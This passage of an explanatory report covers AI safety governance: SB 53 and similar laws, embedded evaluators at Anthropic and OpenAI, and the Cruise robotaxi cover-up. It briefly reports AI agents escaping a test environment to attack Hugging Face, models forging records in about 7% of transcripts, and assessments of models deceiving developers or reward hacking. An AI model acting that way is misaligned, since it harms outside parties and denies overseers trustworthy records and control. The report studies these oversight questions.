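Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for airing the dispute, not for its private position on the contract. But Anthropic's public statements were also the basis of its First Amendment claim. A company that refused in private might provoke less anger, but it would have a weaker case if the government punished it anyway.

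Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $100 million a year, but it told the court that the full measures, including the wider ban, could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be twenty times the contract's maximum annual value. Anthropic was seeking relief in court, so its estimate may be high, but more than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner had already switched to a competitor's model for a government contract.

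Access to a court limited the damage because Anthropic obtained its first order 17 days after suing, before most of the potential business losses occurred. A smaller company might not have had the lawyers to bring two cases at once, or the money to wait for a result.

Employees of the competing laboratories OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in a personal capacity. Former judges, retired officers and technology trade groups filed briefs on its side too. Nearly all the outside briefs in the appeals court supported Anthropic, but it lost there. The support may have mattered more inside the laboratories, where managers depend on staff who are hard to replace, but the court records do not show whether it changed any other company's terms.

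Anthropic kept its limits, but they no longer restrain the Pentagon much, because it can use other companies' models. Other suppliers considering such limits also know what happened to Anthropic. Trade associations told the district court that their members feared similar treatment without warning, and Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the appeals court had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

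## Laws and outside assessors that hold developers to their own rules

When the Pentagon wanted to cross Anthropic's limits, the company could at least point to a contract. An AI laboratory's published safety policy is usually a promise made to no specific party, and before 2026 an American laboratory that broke its own policy risked little beyond its reputation. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to follow the safety policies they publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

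### How California turns a policy into a duty

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

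SB 53 doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. It makes a developer's own promises enforceable, step by step:

1. The developer publishes a framework that covers a list of subjects. They include its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards, its protection of unreleased models against theft, and the risks from models it uses only internally.
2. It must follow that framework, and it must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does.
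3. It publishes a report with each new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, and regularly sends the state a summary of the risks from internal use.
4. If it materially changes the framework, it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days.
5. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.
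6. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a framework requires a review panel to examine every new model's hacking ability before release. SB 53 makes skipping the panel to meet a launch date punishable, but it allows managers to amend the framework first to make the panel optional. They then have 30 days to publish the change, so the model could be on sale before outsiders learn that the review is no longer required.

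The state would have trouble discovering a skipped panel on its own, so it depends on employees to report one. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. A large developer must also offer them an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on its response to a report. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower laws.

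The definition of a critical safety incident mostly covers events that have already killed or injured someone or caused catastrophic damage. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The warnings at OpenAI in May and June 2026 involved no injuries, so the company probably had no duty to report them unless they met that exception. A report at that time might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

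### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

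The European Union's AI Act places duties directly on developers of general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused. The duties apply whether or not a developer signs.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
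| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Framework | Publish and follow it | Publish and follow it | Signatories follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office; the public may see only a summary |
| Changes | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Same as California | Send to the AI Office with an explanation |
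| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Whistleblowers | Special protection for safety staff | No special protection; general state law applies | EU whistleblower law; signatories promise not to retaliate |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

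New York has also given its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules under the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could therefore demand more detail from developers without new legislation.

The EU code goes further in substance because signatories agree to continue developing or releasing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This commitment resembles Anthropic's withdrawn promise to pause, but signatories write their own criteria for acceptable risk.

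Members of the US Congress have proposed three major bills to regulate the most advanced AI, but none had become law by 4 December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would let the federal government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place.

### The allegation against OpenAI

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated it by skipping safeguards that the company's own framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance". The company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that can work alone for long periods, and said its tests had not found that GPT-5.3-Codex could.

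OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. This defence works only if the framework already had that meaning. If the clarification materially changed the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a revised framework and justify the change, so a sentence in one model's safety report would not have been enough.

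OpenAI also handled two uncertainties differently. Its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached High in cybersecurity, but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for long-range autonomy, but in that case it concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. In court, the attorney general would bear the burden of proof, so an unclear rule would tend to help the company that wrote it.

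The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so outsiders can't tell whether it is pursuing the allegation. SB 53 also matters to the dispute over whether the models behind the Hugging Face attack had reached Critical, because if they had, the law made the framework's requirements at that level a legal duty.

### Whether penalties lead to weaker rules

A company that can be punished only for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are easy to comply with. If it promises an outside review of every model, it can be fined for missing one, while a rival that made no such promise cannot. Vague wording also helps a company avoid punishment, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests.

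The strength of this incentive depends partly on the fine. The smallest company covered by SB 53 takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum penalty for one violation. A fine that small gives a developer little reason to weaken its rules, or to follow them when a launch is at stake. A public finding that it broke the law could hurt a developer much more, particularly if it is selling shares. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' revenue, so it should give developers more reason both to follow their rules and to promise less in them.

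Frameworks revised since the law passed provide little evidence on whether it leads companies to weaken their promises. OpenAI had already made its release standard vaguer in April 2025, before SB 53 was in its final form. Of the eight changes to Anthropic's policy compared earlier, three of the four made before Newsom signed the law loosened the policy, as did two of the four made after. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, the most important loosening, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, but it attributed the change to careless rivals rather than legal risk. Companies seem willing to weaken voluntary promises without a law pushing them to do so.

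A clearer effect is that companies now write separate documents for the law. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. OpenAI published its own Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, three months after the Midas Project's allegation. It repeats OpenAI's existing definition of Critical hacking ability, so a legal version need not be weaker. But a company can now put the promises it is sure of keeping in the legal document and leave the ambitious ones in the voluntary policy, which it can revise without giving the state a reason.

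SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy could therefore be liable, unless it made the claim reasonably and in good faith.

Supporters of such laws can answer the objection in several ways. SB 53 lists the subjects a company must cover, so a company can't leave out a subject such as internal use, though it can still set a threshold so high that no model will reach it soon. Publication lets outsiders compare the texts, as Coggins and colleagues did with OpenAI's, but this restrains a company only if customers, recruits or investors care about the result. The duty to justify changes may be more useful than it looks. The law sets no standard for a good reason, but a false reason could count as a misleading statement, and internal emails that contradicted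 it would become evidence.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

A law that requires a company to follow its own rules works only if someone can find out what the company did. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it doesn't require them to use any. The EU code generally calls for independent evaluation of models with systemic risk, with exceptions such as when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

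Anthropic went beyond both after Amodei promised in September 2026 to bring evaluators into the company. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with employee-like access who can watch models during training, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started to receive such access.

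METR's six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic equipment, with access to internal tools similar to that of the company's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, but it can require the team to remove information in categories fixed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories.

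The first major result shows how much that power matters. METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with employees and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

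METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's staff found most informative. The staff could still state their main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. Redaction was less of a problem in an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

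Access to private documents also let METR check what Anthropic told the public. Anthropic's public risk report that August described the speed-up from AI as significant but still short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two but added that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but the published report gave readers no way to see how close that estimate was to the threshold.

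Anthropic made the redactions because the details could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but it is a reason to keep the material from competitors, not from every public authority. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report in November, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

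METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, though it used free access to the company's models. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) are also sensible, since they rule out owning shares in the company or depending on it financially. Accenture, a consulting firm also working with Anthropic as an evaluator, may find independence harder because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a commercial reason to stay on good terms with developers. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

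### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September 2026. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilot agreements that are narrower than that promise.

| Assessor | What it examines |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
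| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

The assessors can see much that outsiders normally can't, including some unreleased models, training records and internal test results. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce has six weeks from early December, and its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

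Critics focus on limits to the assessors' communication with employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone outside a pre-approved group contacts Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

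The restrictions would have mattered in the summer. Internal messages might have shown whether anyone escalated the late-May warnings, and a frank conversation might have revealed why staff let the test run on 27 June. Even then, Apollo Research could not publish what employees told it unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that allow Apollo to disclose when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

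OpenAI can request redactions from both Apollo and Transluce. Transluce also can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although an unreleased prototype drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce gives its complete findings, including those it can't publish, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, and it can take disputes directly to the committee. This makes it harder for directors to claim later that they weren't informed.

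Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, and OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire is less independent. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

### What a full audit would require

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would need deep but secure access to non-public information. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

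By that measure, Transluce's six-week look at selected tests is near the bottom of the scale. METR's work at Anthropic is broader but still relies largely on records the company supplies. To reach the highest level, auditors would need a way to confirm that such records are genuine and complete. They would also have to watch for false records made by the models themselves, which Wijk and colleagues found in about 7% of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack.

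Ajeya Cotra, who took part in that investigation, doubts that the field is ready for audits. A financial auditor checks accounts against an agreed standard, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies rarely make structured claims about risk that anyone could clearly confirm or refute. Researchers also lack settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so an auditor who certified a model as safe would mostly be offering an opinion.

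This objection is strong against audits of risk but much weaker against audits of conduct. An outsider with access to the records can determine whether a review panel met before a release, whether a test environment was connected to the internet, or whether staff paused a test within 30 minutes of an alert. A case under SB 53 would often depend on the same kinds of facts. A developer could make more of its commitments checkable by writing them as specific actions like these.

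By 15 December 2026, Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A government that takes up the proposal should remember that it comes from a company the evaluators would assess.

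## What leaders do when a commitment becomes costly

Regulators and outside assessors depend heavily on what a company's leaders choose to tell them. In October 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), was carrying passengers in San Francisco without drivers and wanted to expand there. GM had told investors that safety would remain "the gating metric" as Cruise grew. That month, Cruise's leaders had a few hours to decide what to say about the worst accident in Cruise's history.

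The boards of Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how Cruise had dealt with its regulators, and Cruise (2024) published the firm's report. The investigators reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, and their remit did not include the safety of the cars.

### Cruise on the day after the accident

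On the evening of 2 October, a Nissan driver hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging the woman about 20 feet.

| Time on 3 October | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3:45 a.m. | An engineer posts in the emergency channel, which has 77 members at the time, that the car moved with the woman apparently underneath |
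| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a crisis meeting that discusses the dragging; the chief operating officer messages the chief executive and other senior leaders |
| 6:45 a.m. | Senior leaders discuss the dragging and leave their public statement unchanged |
| 10:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs NHTSA; the video connection fails and nobody mentions the dragging |
| 11:30 a.m. | Cruise briefs the California DMV; again nobody mentions it |
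| 12:40 p.m. | Engineers ask senior leaders whether to ground the fleet; the leaders decide against it |
| 1:40 p.m. | Cruise sends NHTSA the full video |
| 2:37 p.m. | Cruise files a written report with NHTSA that omits the dragging |
| 3:30 p.m. | City officials see the full video and ask about the dragging |

The news reached Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, within three hours of the engineer's message, so structural secrecy doesn't explain what he and his closest colleagues decided. The news spread less well between departments, and the chief legal officer and the vice-president for global government affairs both said they had gone into briefings without knowing about the dragging.

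Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with the press. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car for the accident without mentioning the Nissan, and one executive wrote that "we are under siege". The leaders had good reason to correct this. But when they learned about the dragging, they decided not to amend their own statement, and one participant recalled the argument that editing it would hurt Cruise's credibility. Staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car had stopped immediately after hitting the woman.

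Cruise's employees planned to play the video for regulators and wait for questions. According to notes from a preparatory meeting, the dragging was the "biggest issue candidly". But when the connection faltered, nobody described what the officials might have missed. The DMV maintains it never saw the part of the video that showed the dragging. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably tried to show it, but also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice it.

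The firm blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It also found that nobody had taken charge of giving every agency the same complete account. Cruise had a written plan for such emergencies, but at least one interviewee said staff had abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". Cruise left its crash reports to NHTSA largely to a paralegal, who said he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first one. NHTSA's form asked for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise did not describe the dragging until its third report, after GM had urged a closer review.

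It is harder to settle whether anyone meant to deceive the regulators. In January 2024, Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish intent to deceive, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video and shown it to city officials. That November, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, as the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Neither account is conclusive, because Quinn Emanuel may have been lenient towards Cruise, which had hired it, and Cruise may have admitted to the charge to avoid a trial. In both accounts, Cruise's written report left out something that many of its employees knew.

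### The decision to keep driving

The leaders' decision about the fleet received less attention, although it affected safety more directly. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, thought the data did not justify grounding the cars, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case".

Cruise said its cars had driven more than five million miles before this first pedestrian injury. That record is evidence of how rarely the cars injured people, but it is almost no evidence of what they would do with someone trapped underneath. Cruise's leaders had one highly relevant case, and in it the car had driven off. Like OpenAI's on-call staff in June 2026, they put the burden of proof on those who wanted to stop.

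The fleet kept running in San Francisco for three more weeks. By 2 November, Cruise had developed software that would have kept the car still, so grounding the fleet on 3 October might have interrupted service for only about a month.

The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), issued on 24 October, gave two grounds: Cruise's cars were unsafe for the public, and the company had misrepresented safety information. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a self-inflicted wound, which fits the second ground. But the first concerned how the car had behaved, so Cruise might have lost its permit even if its employees had been completely candid.

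### The penalties and the end of the robotaxi business

California's Public Utilities Commission fined Cruise $112,500, its maximum, for withholding information for 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). SFist (2024) reports that the commission relied on Quinn Emanuel's report and declined to conduct the independent investigation San Francisco's transport agency had requested. Cruise also paid $1.5 million under NHTSA's *Consent Order* and $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge.

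Those three fines total about $2.1 million, less than one day of the savings GM later expected from restructuring Cruise (more than $1 billion a year, or about $2.7 million a day). Losing the permit hurt far more. The agreement in the criminal case also lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks its terms within three years.

NHTSA's order also required Cruise to report regularly for two years on its safety measurements, including any results it had decided would mean shrinking its operations. The company therefore had to consider in advance what would make it pull back, whereas its leaders had improvised on 3 October.

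Nine senior figures, including Vogt, left Cruise, and the company cut 24% of its staff, according to Carscoops. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business. It had invested more than $10 billion in Cruise since 2016, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024).

GM said its reasons were growing competition and the time and money needed to expand. The accident probably contributed by keeping Cruise's driverless cars off the road while rivals continued, but Cruise was also losing money. GM has not ruled out a return. Popa (2026) reports in *GM says its self-driving cars will eventually double as robotaxis* that GM's chief product officer expects its personal self-driving cars to move towards robotaxi service.

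### Research on leaders and safety

Most studies of safety leadership cover workplaces such as mines, building sites and factories. *Impact of leadership styles on safety performance in risky workplaces* is a meta-analysis of 102 articles with 107,109 participants in 24 countries. It examined 21 leadership styles and found that 17 correlated with safety performance, mostly at 0.3 or higher. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that a team with an above-average leader has about a 60% chance of above-average safety, compared with 50% if there were no correlation.

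*The Effect of Safety Leadership on Safety Participation of Employee* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) combined 35 samples to study how leadership relates to safety participation, meaning voluntary efforts such as helping colleagues work safely. Transformational leadership, which motivates people through example and shared purpose, had the strongest association with participation. Transactional leadership, which relies on monitoring, rewards and correction, had a weaker association, and passive leadership had none.

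Keeping a design-time commitment is mostly safety compliance, which *Divergent effects of transformational leadership on safety compliance* defines as the safety behaviour a job formally requires. Sharon Clarke's 2013 meta-analysis, *Safety leadership*, linked compliance mainly to active monitoring and correction. A leader who regularly checks that the test environment is sealed may therefore do more to keep it sealed than one who gives inspiring speeches about safety.

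These are correlations, and many come from surveys in which workers rate both their leader and their own behaviour. People who like their boss may rate both generously. A crew that already works carefully can also raise its leader's ratings.

Field experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication* (2014), Dov Zohar and Tal Polachek randomly assigned supervisors to receive either two feedback sessions or none. Supervisors in the feedback group learned how far they had combined safety with production in everyday conversations, based on what their workers remembered of the most recent conversation. Independent audit scores and safety climate (workers' sense of how much priority safety really had) improved in the feedback group but not in the control group. Workers' reported safety behaviour changed in both groups,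 so the feedback may not explain that change.

In an earlier study, Zohar gave supervisors weekly feedback on how often they talked to workers about safety, and showed their managers the same figures. *Modifying Supervisory Practices to Improve Subunit Safety* (2002) reports that minor injuries fell and more workers wore earplugs, while supervisors in the control groups did not change their behavior.

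Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise a concern with a boss. Such interviews show that silence is common, but not that leaders cause it.

In *Influence of Surgeon Behavior on Trainee Willingness to Speak Up* (2014), Barzallo Salazar and colleagues ran an experiment with 55 medical students during a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged the others, then gave them a wrong instruction. About 82% of the encouraged students challenged it, compared with 30% of the others.

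These experiments support the claim that immediate supervisors can change everyday behaviour, sometimes quickly. They didn't involve chief executives, or decisions that could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Researchers can measure earplug use and minor injuries within weeks, whereas an AI company may go years without a serious breach. The surgical experiment is probably the most relevant to AI companies, because an engineer who wants to stop a test may also have to contradict a more senior expert in the middle of a task.

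Culture may make the findings harder to apply to AI companies. The software writer Luu argues that the conduct Quinn Emanuel condemned is normal in technology companies, and probably more open than the conduct at most large ones. This is one observer's opinion, but if it is right, AI companies that recruit from the same industry will have more to change than a mine with an established safety culture.

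They could still copy Zohar's method with little effort. Someone outside the management chain could ask a few employees each week what their manager said the last time a safety check threatened a deadline, then give the manager a summary of the answers.

### How leaders teach people what matters

Zohar's work suggests why such conversations matter. Employees hear from every manager that safety comes first, so they learn more from what happens when safety conflicts with another goal. If a manager talks about containment all year but skips one check to meet a launch date, the team will remember the skipped check.

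Suppose an engineer pauses a large training run over an alert that turns out to be harmless. If the manager asks in front of everyone why the team has lost a day, the next engineer will look for more evidence before pausing. The manager can avoid this by thanking the engineer and reviewing the alert later, without treating the pause as a mistake. The manager's response matters most the first time, when the rest of the team doesn't yet know whether the company meant what it said about stopping.

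Rewards can also undermine a safety commitment. In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel found that injury rates were higher at American companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at companies that missed them or beat them comfortably. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that pressure on executives to hit a financial target reaches people far below them. A laboratory that pays bonuses for shipping on time and nothing for a justified delay should expect similar pressure on its safety commitments.

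Leaders need to do more than ask for bad news. *'I want to see red'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that GM's engineering leaders now say they want to see warnings that a project is in trouble. They are trying to develop electric-car batteries faster, and they treat a project with no warnings as too unambitious. This may encourage honesty about schedules. Safety warnings need a different response, because a team used to carrying on despite warnings could easily carry on after one that should make it stop.

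At Cruise, bad news reached leaders, but they did too little about it. Employees suggested keeping a small crisis team together after the larger one disbanded on the evening of 3 October. The chief legal officer and others supported the idea, but nobody carried it out. Staff who see this may reasonably conclude that reporting a problem achieves little.

Who grants exceptions also matters. Vogt was leading Cruise's expansion, and he and West decided whether the fleet could keep running. An executive who has promised investors a launch date will struggle to judge impartially whether a safety limit can wait. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons partly avoids this problem, because the officials who ask for a waiver cannot grant it.

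### Whether replacing leaders helps

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) gives a reason to doubt that better leaders would prevent such failures. Perrow argued that some systems are so complex, and their parts so tightly connected, that small faults will eventually combine in ways nobody can foresee or stop in time. His main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, and the operators had to interpret confusing, partly contradictory instruments while the accident developed. Barkett and colleagues recount that the operators had been trained for other combinations of faults.

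Vaughan likewise traced the *Challenger* launch to NASA's organisation, not to reckless managers. Barkett and colleagues warn that blaming bad people is comforting because it suggests removing them will solve the problem.

NASA's later history is strong evidence for this objection. Most of the managers involved in the *Challenger* launch had left by February 2003, when the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its return to Earth, killing its seven astronauts. Foam had struck *Columbia*'s wing during launch, as it had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that schedule pressure, tolerance of anomalies and a weak safety organisation had returned to NASA.

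But the same board held leaders responsible for changing NASA's culture. Leaders decide who reports to whom, how much funding safety staff get, and whose objection can stop work. Uber's leaders set up a separate safety department within months of the Tempe crash, so they could presumably have done so earlier.

The events at Cruise don't fit a purely structural explanation either. Its leaders left a misleading statement uncorrected after they had discussed the dragging, and no complex interaction forced them to. The paralegal's omission had a structural cause, though, because Cruise's leaders had set up a process that let someone without the facts file the report. GM closed the robotaxi business about a year after replacing the leadership, so we never learned whether new people would have handled another serious accident better.

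The two views are easier to reconcile if we consider when a leader acts. During an emergency, the organisation's existing structure limits what even a careful executive hears and can do. Months earlier, the same executive can change that structure, for instance by authorising an engineer to ground the fleet without asking. If every reporting line stays in place, replacing the chief executive probably changes much less than it appears to.

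### What a board can do about its chief executive

Giving that authority to an engineer also limits the chief executive, who may not want this. A board of directors can usually insist on it, because it can dismiss the chief executive, set their pay and order an investigation. The board's main weakness is that directors often learn about the company from the executive they are supposed to supervise.

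Courts in Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor their company's central risk, a modest standard since the effort doesn't have to succeed. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the state's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell after contaminated products had killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no system of its own for monitoring food safety. A lower court allowed a similar case against Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

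Cruise's experience suggests that distance from daily pressure helps. GM largely left Cruise to run itself, yet GM's intervention led to the first written report to NHTSA that described the dragging. The GM and Cruise boards hired Quinn Emanuel on 25 October, the day after the DMV's suspension and more than three weeks after the accident. They asked the firm about disclosure, not about whether the fleet should have stopped, so the firm's report describes that decision only briefly.

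Quinn Emanuel recommended a new regulatory team that would report directly to the chief executive, with oversight by the board. This would solve the problem of nobody being in charge, but it would help less if the pressure came from the chief executive. The board could meet the head of safety without the chief executive, and require its own approval before anyone dismissed the head of safety. It could also ask for every safety objection that the chief executive had overruled, with the reasons. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that companies answer safety objections in writing and let those objections bypass the managers under pressure to ship.

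The power to dismiss the chief executive is much harder to use. OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. They had not accused him of breaking a particular safety commitment, and they gave so little explanation that employees had few reasons to side with them.

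A board can also lack the will to act, because directors may depend on the chief executive for their seats or share the chief executive's desire for growth. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of the company's directors, is one attempt to reduce that dependence. Even independent directors will find it easier to enforce a specific limit they approved before the pressure began than to argue in a crisis that their chief executive has the wrong priorities. Such a limit could, for example, require the company to ground its fleet after any unexplained movement following a collision.

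## Which arrangements make commitments last

A board can approve a safety limit months in advance, but its members won't be there when someone wants to ignore it. Whether the limit holds then depends on who can set it aside, who bears the burden of proof, and whether anyone would notice a violation. The table compares the seven main cases on these points.

| Case | Commitment | Pressure | Who could set it aside | Who had to prove what | How the departure came to light | Outcome |
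|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test cars | Two people in each car | Wish to run more cars | Operations managers | Nobody had to show that one person was enough | A fatal crash | Uber restored the second person |
| Coding agents | A person approves risky actions | Deadlines and constant interruptions | The user, with a click | The user needed no reason to approve | Usage data and an experiment | Anthropic moved most checks to software |
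| OpenAI's test environment | Agents stay off the internet | Lost research time | Staff who let the work continue | Staff looked for proof of danger before stopping | Internal warnings from May, with an effective response only in July | Agents attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI's Critical threshold | Adequate safeguards before work continues | Sales and a planned share offering | The chief executive, subject to the board | OpenAI had to rule out Critical ability, then judged its own safeguards | No clear departure | Partial pauses, then release |
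| Anthropic's promise to pause | Pause if safeguards fall behind | Less careful rivals | The board | Anthropic had to show adequate safeguards; since February 2026 it mostly has to explain the risk | Anthropic announced the revision | Anthropic withdrew the promise |
| Anthropic's military limits | No fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans | Government threats | Anthropic, by signing new terms | The government had to justify its measures in court | No known departure | Anthropic kept the limits and lost government business |
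| Cruise's driverless cars | Growth only as safety allows | Expansion and bad press | The chief executive and chief operating officer | Anyone who wanted to ground the fleet had to make the case | Officials saw the full video | California suspended the permit |

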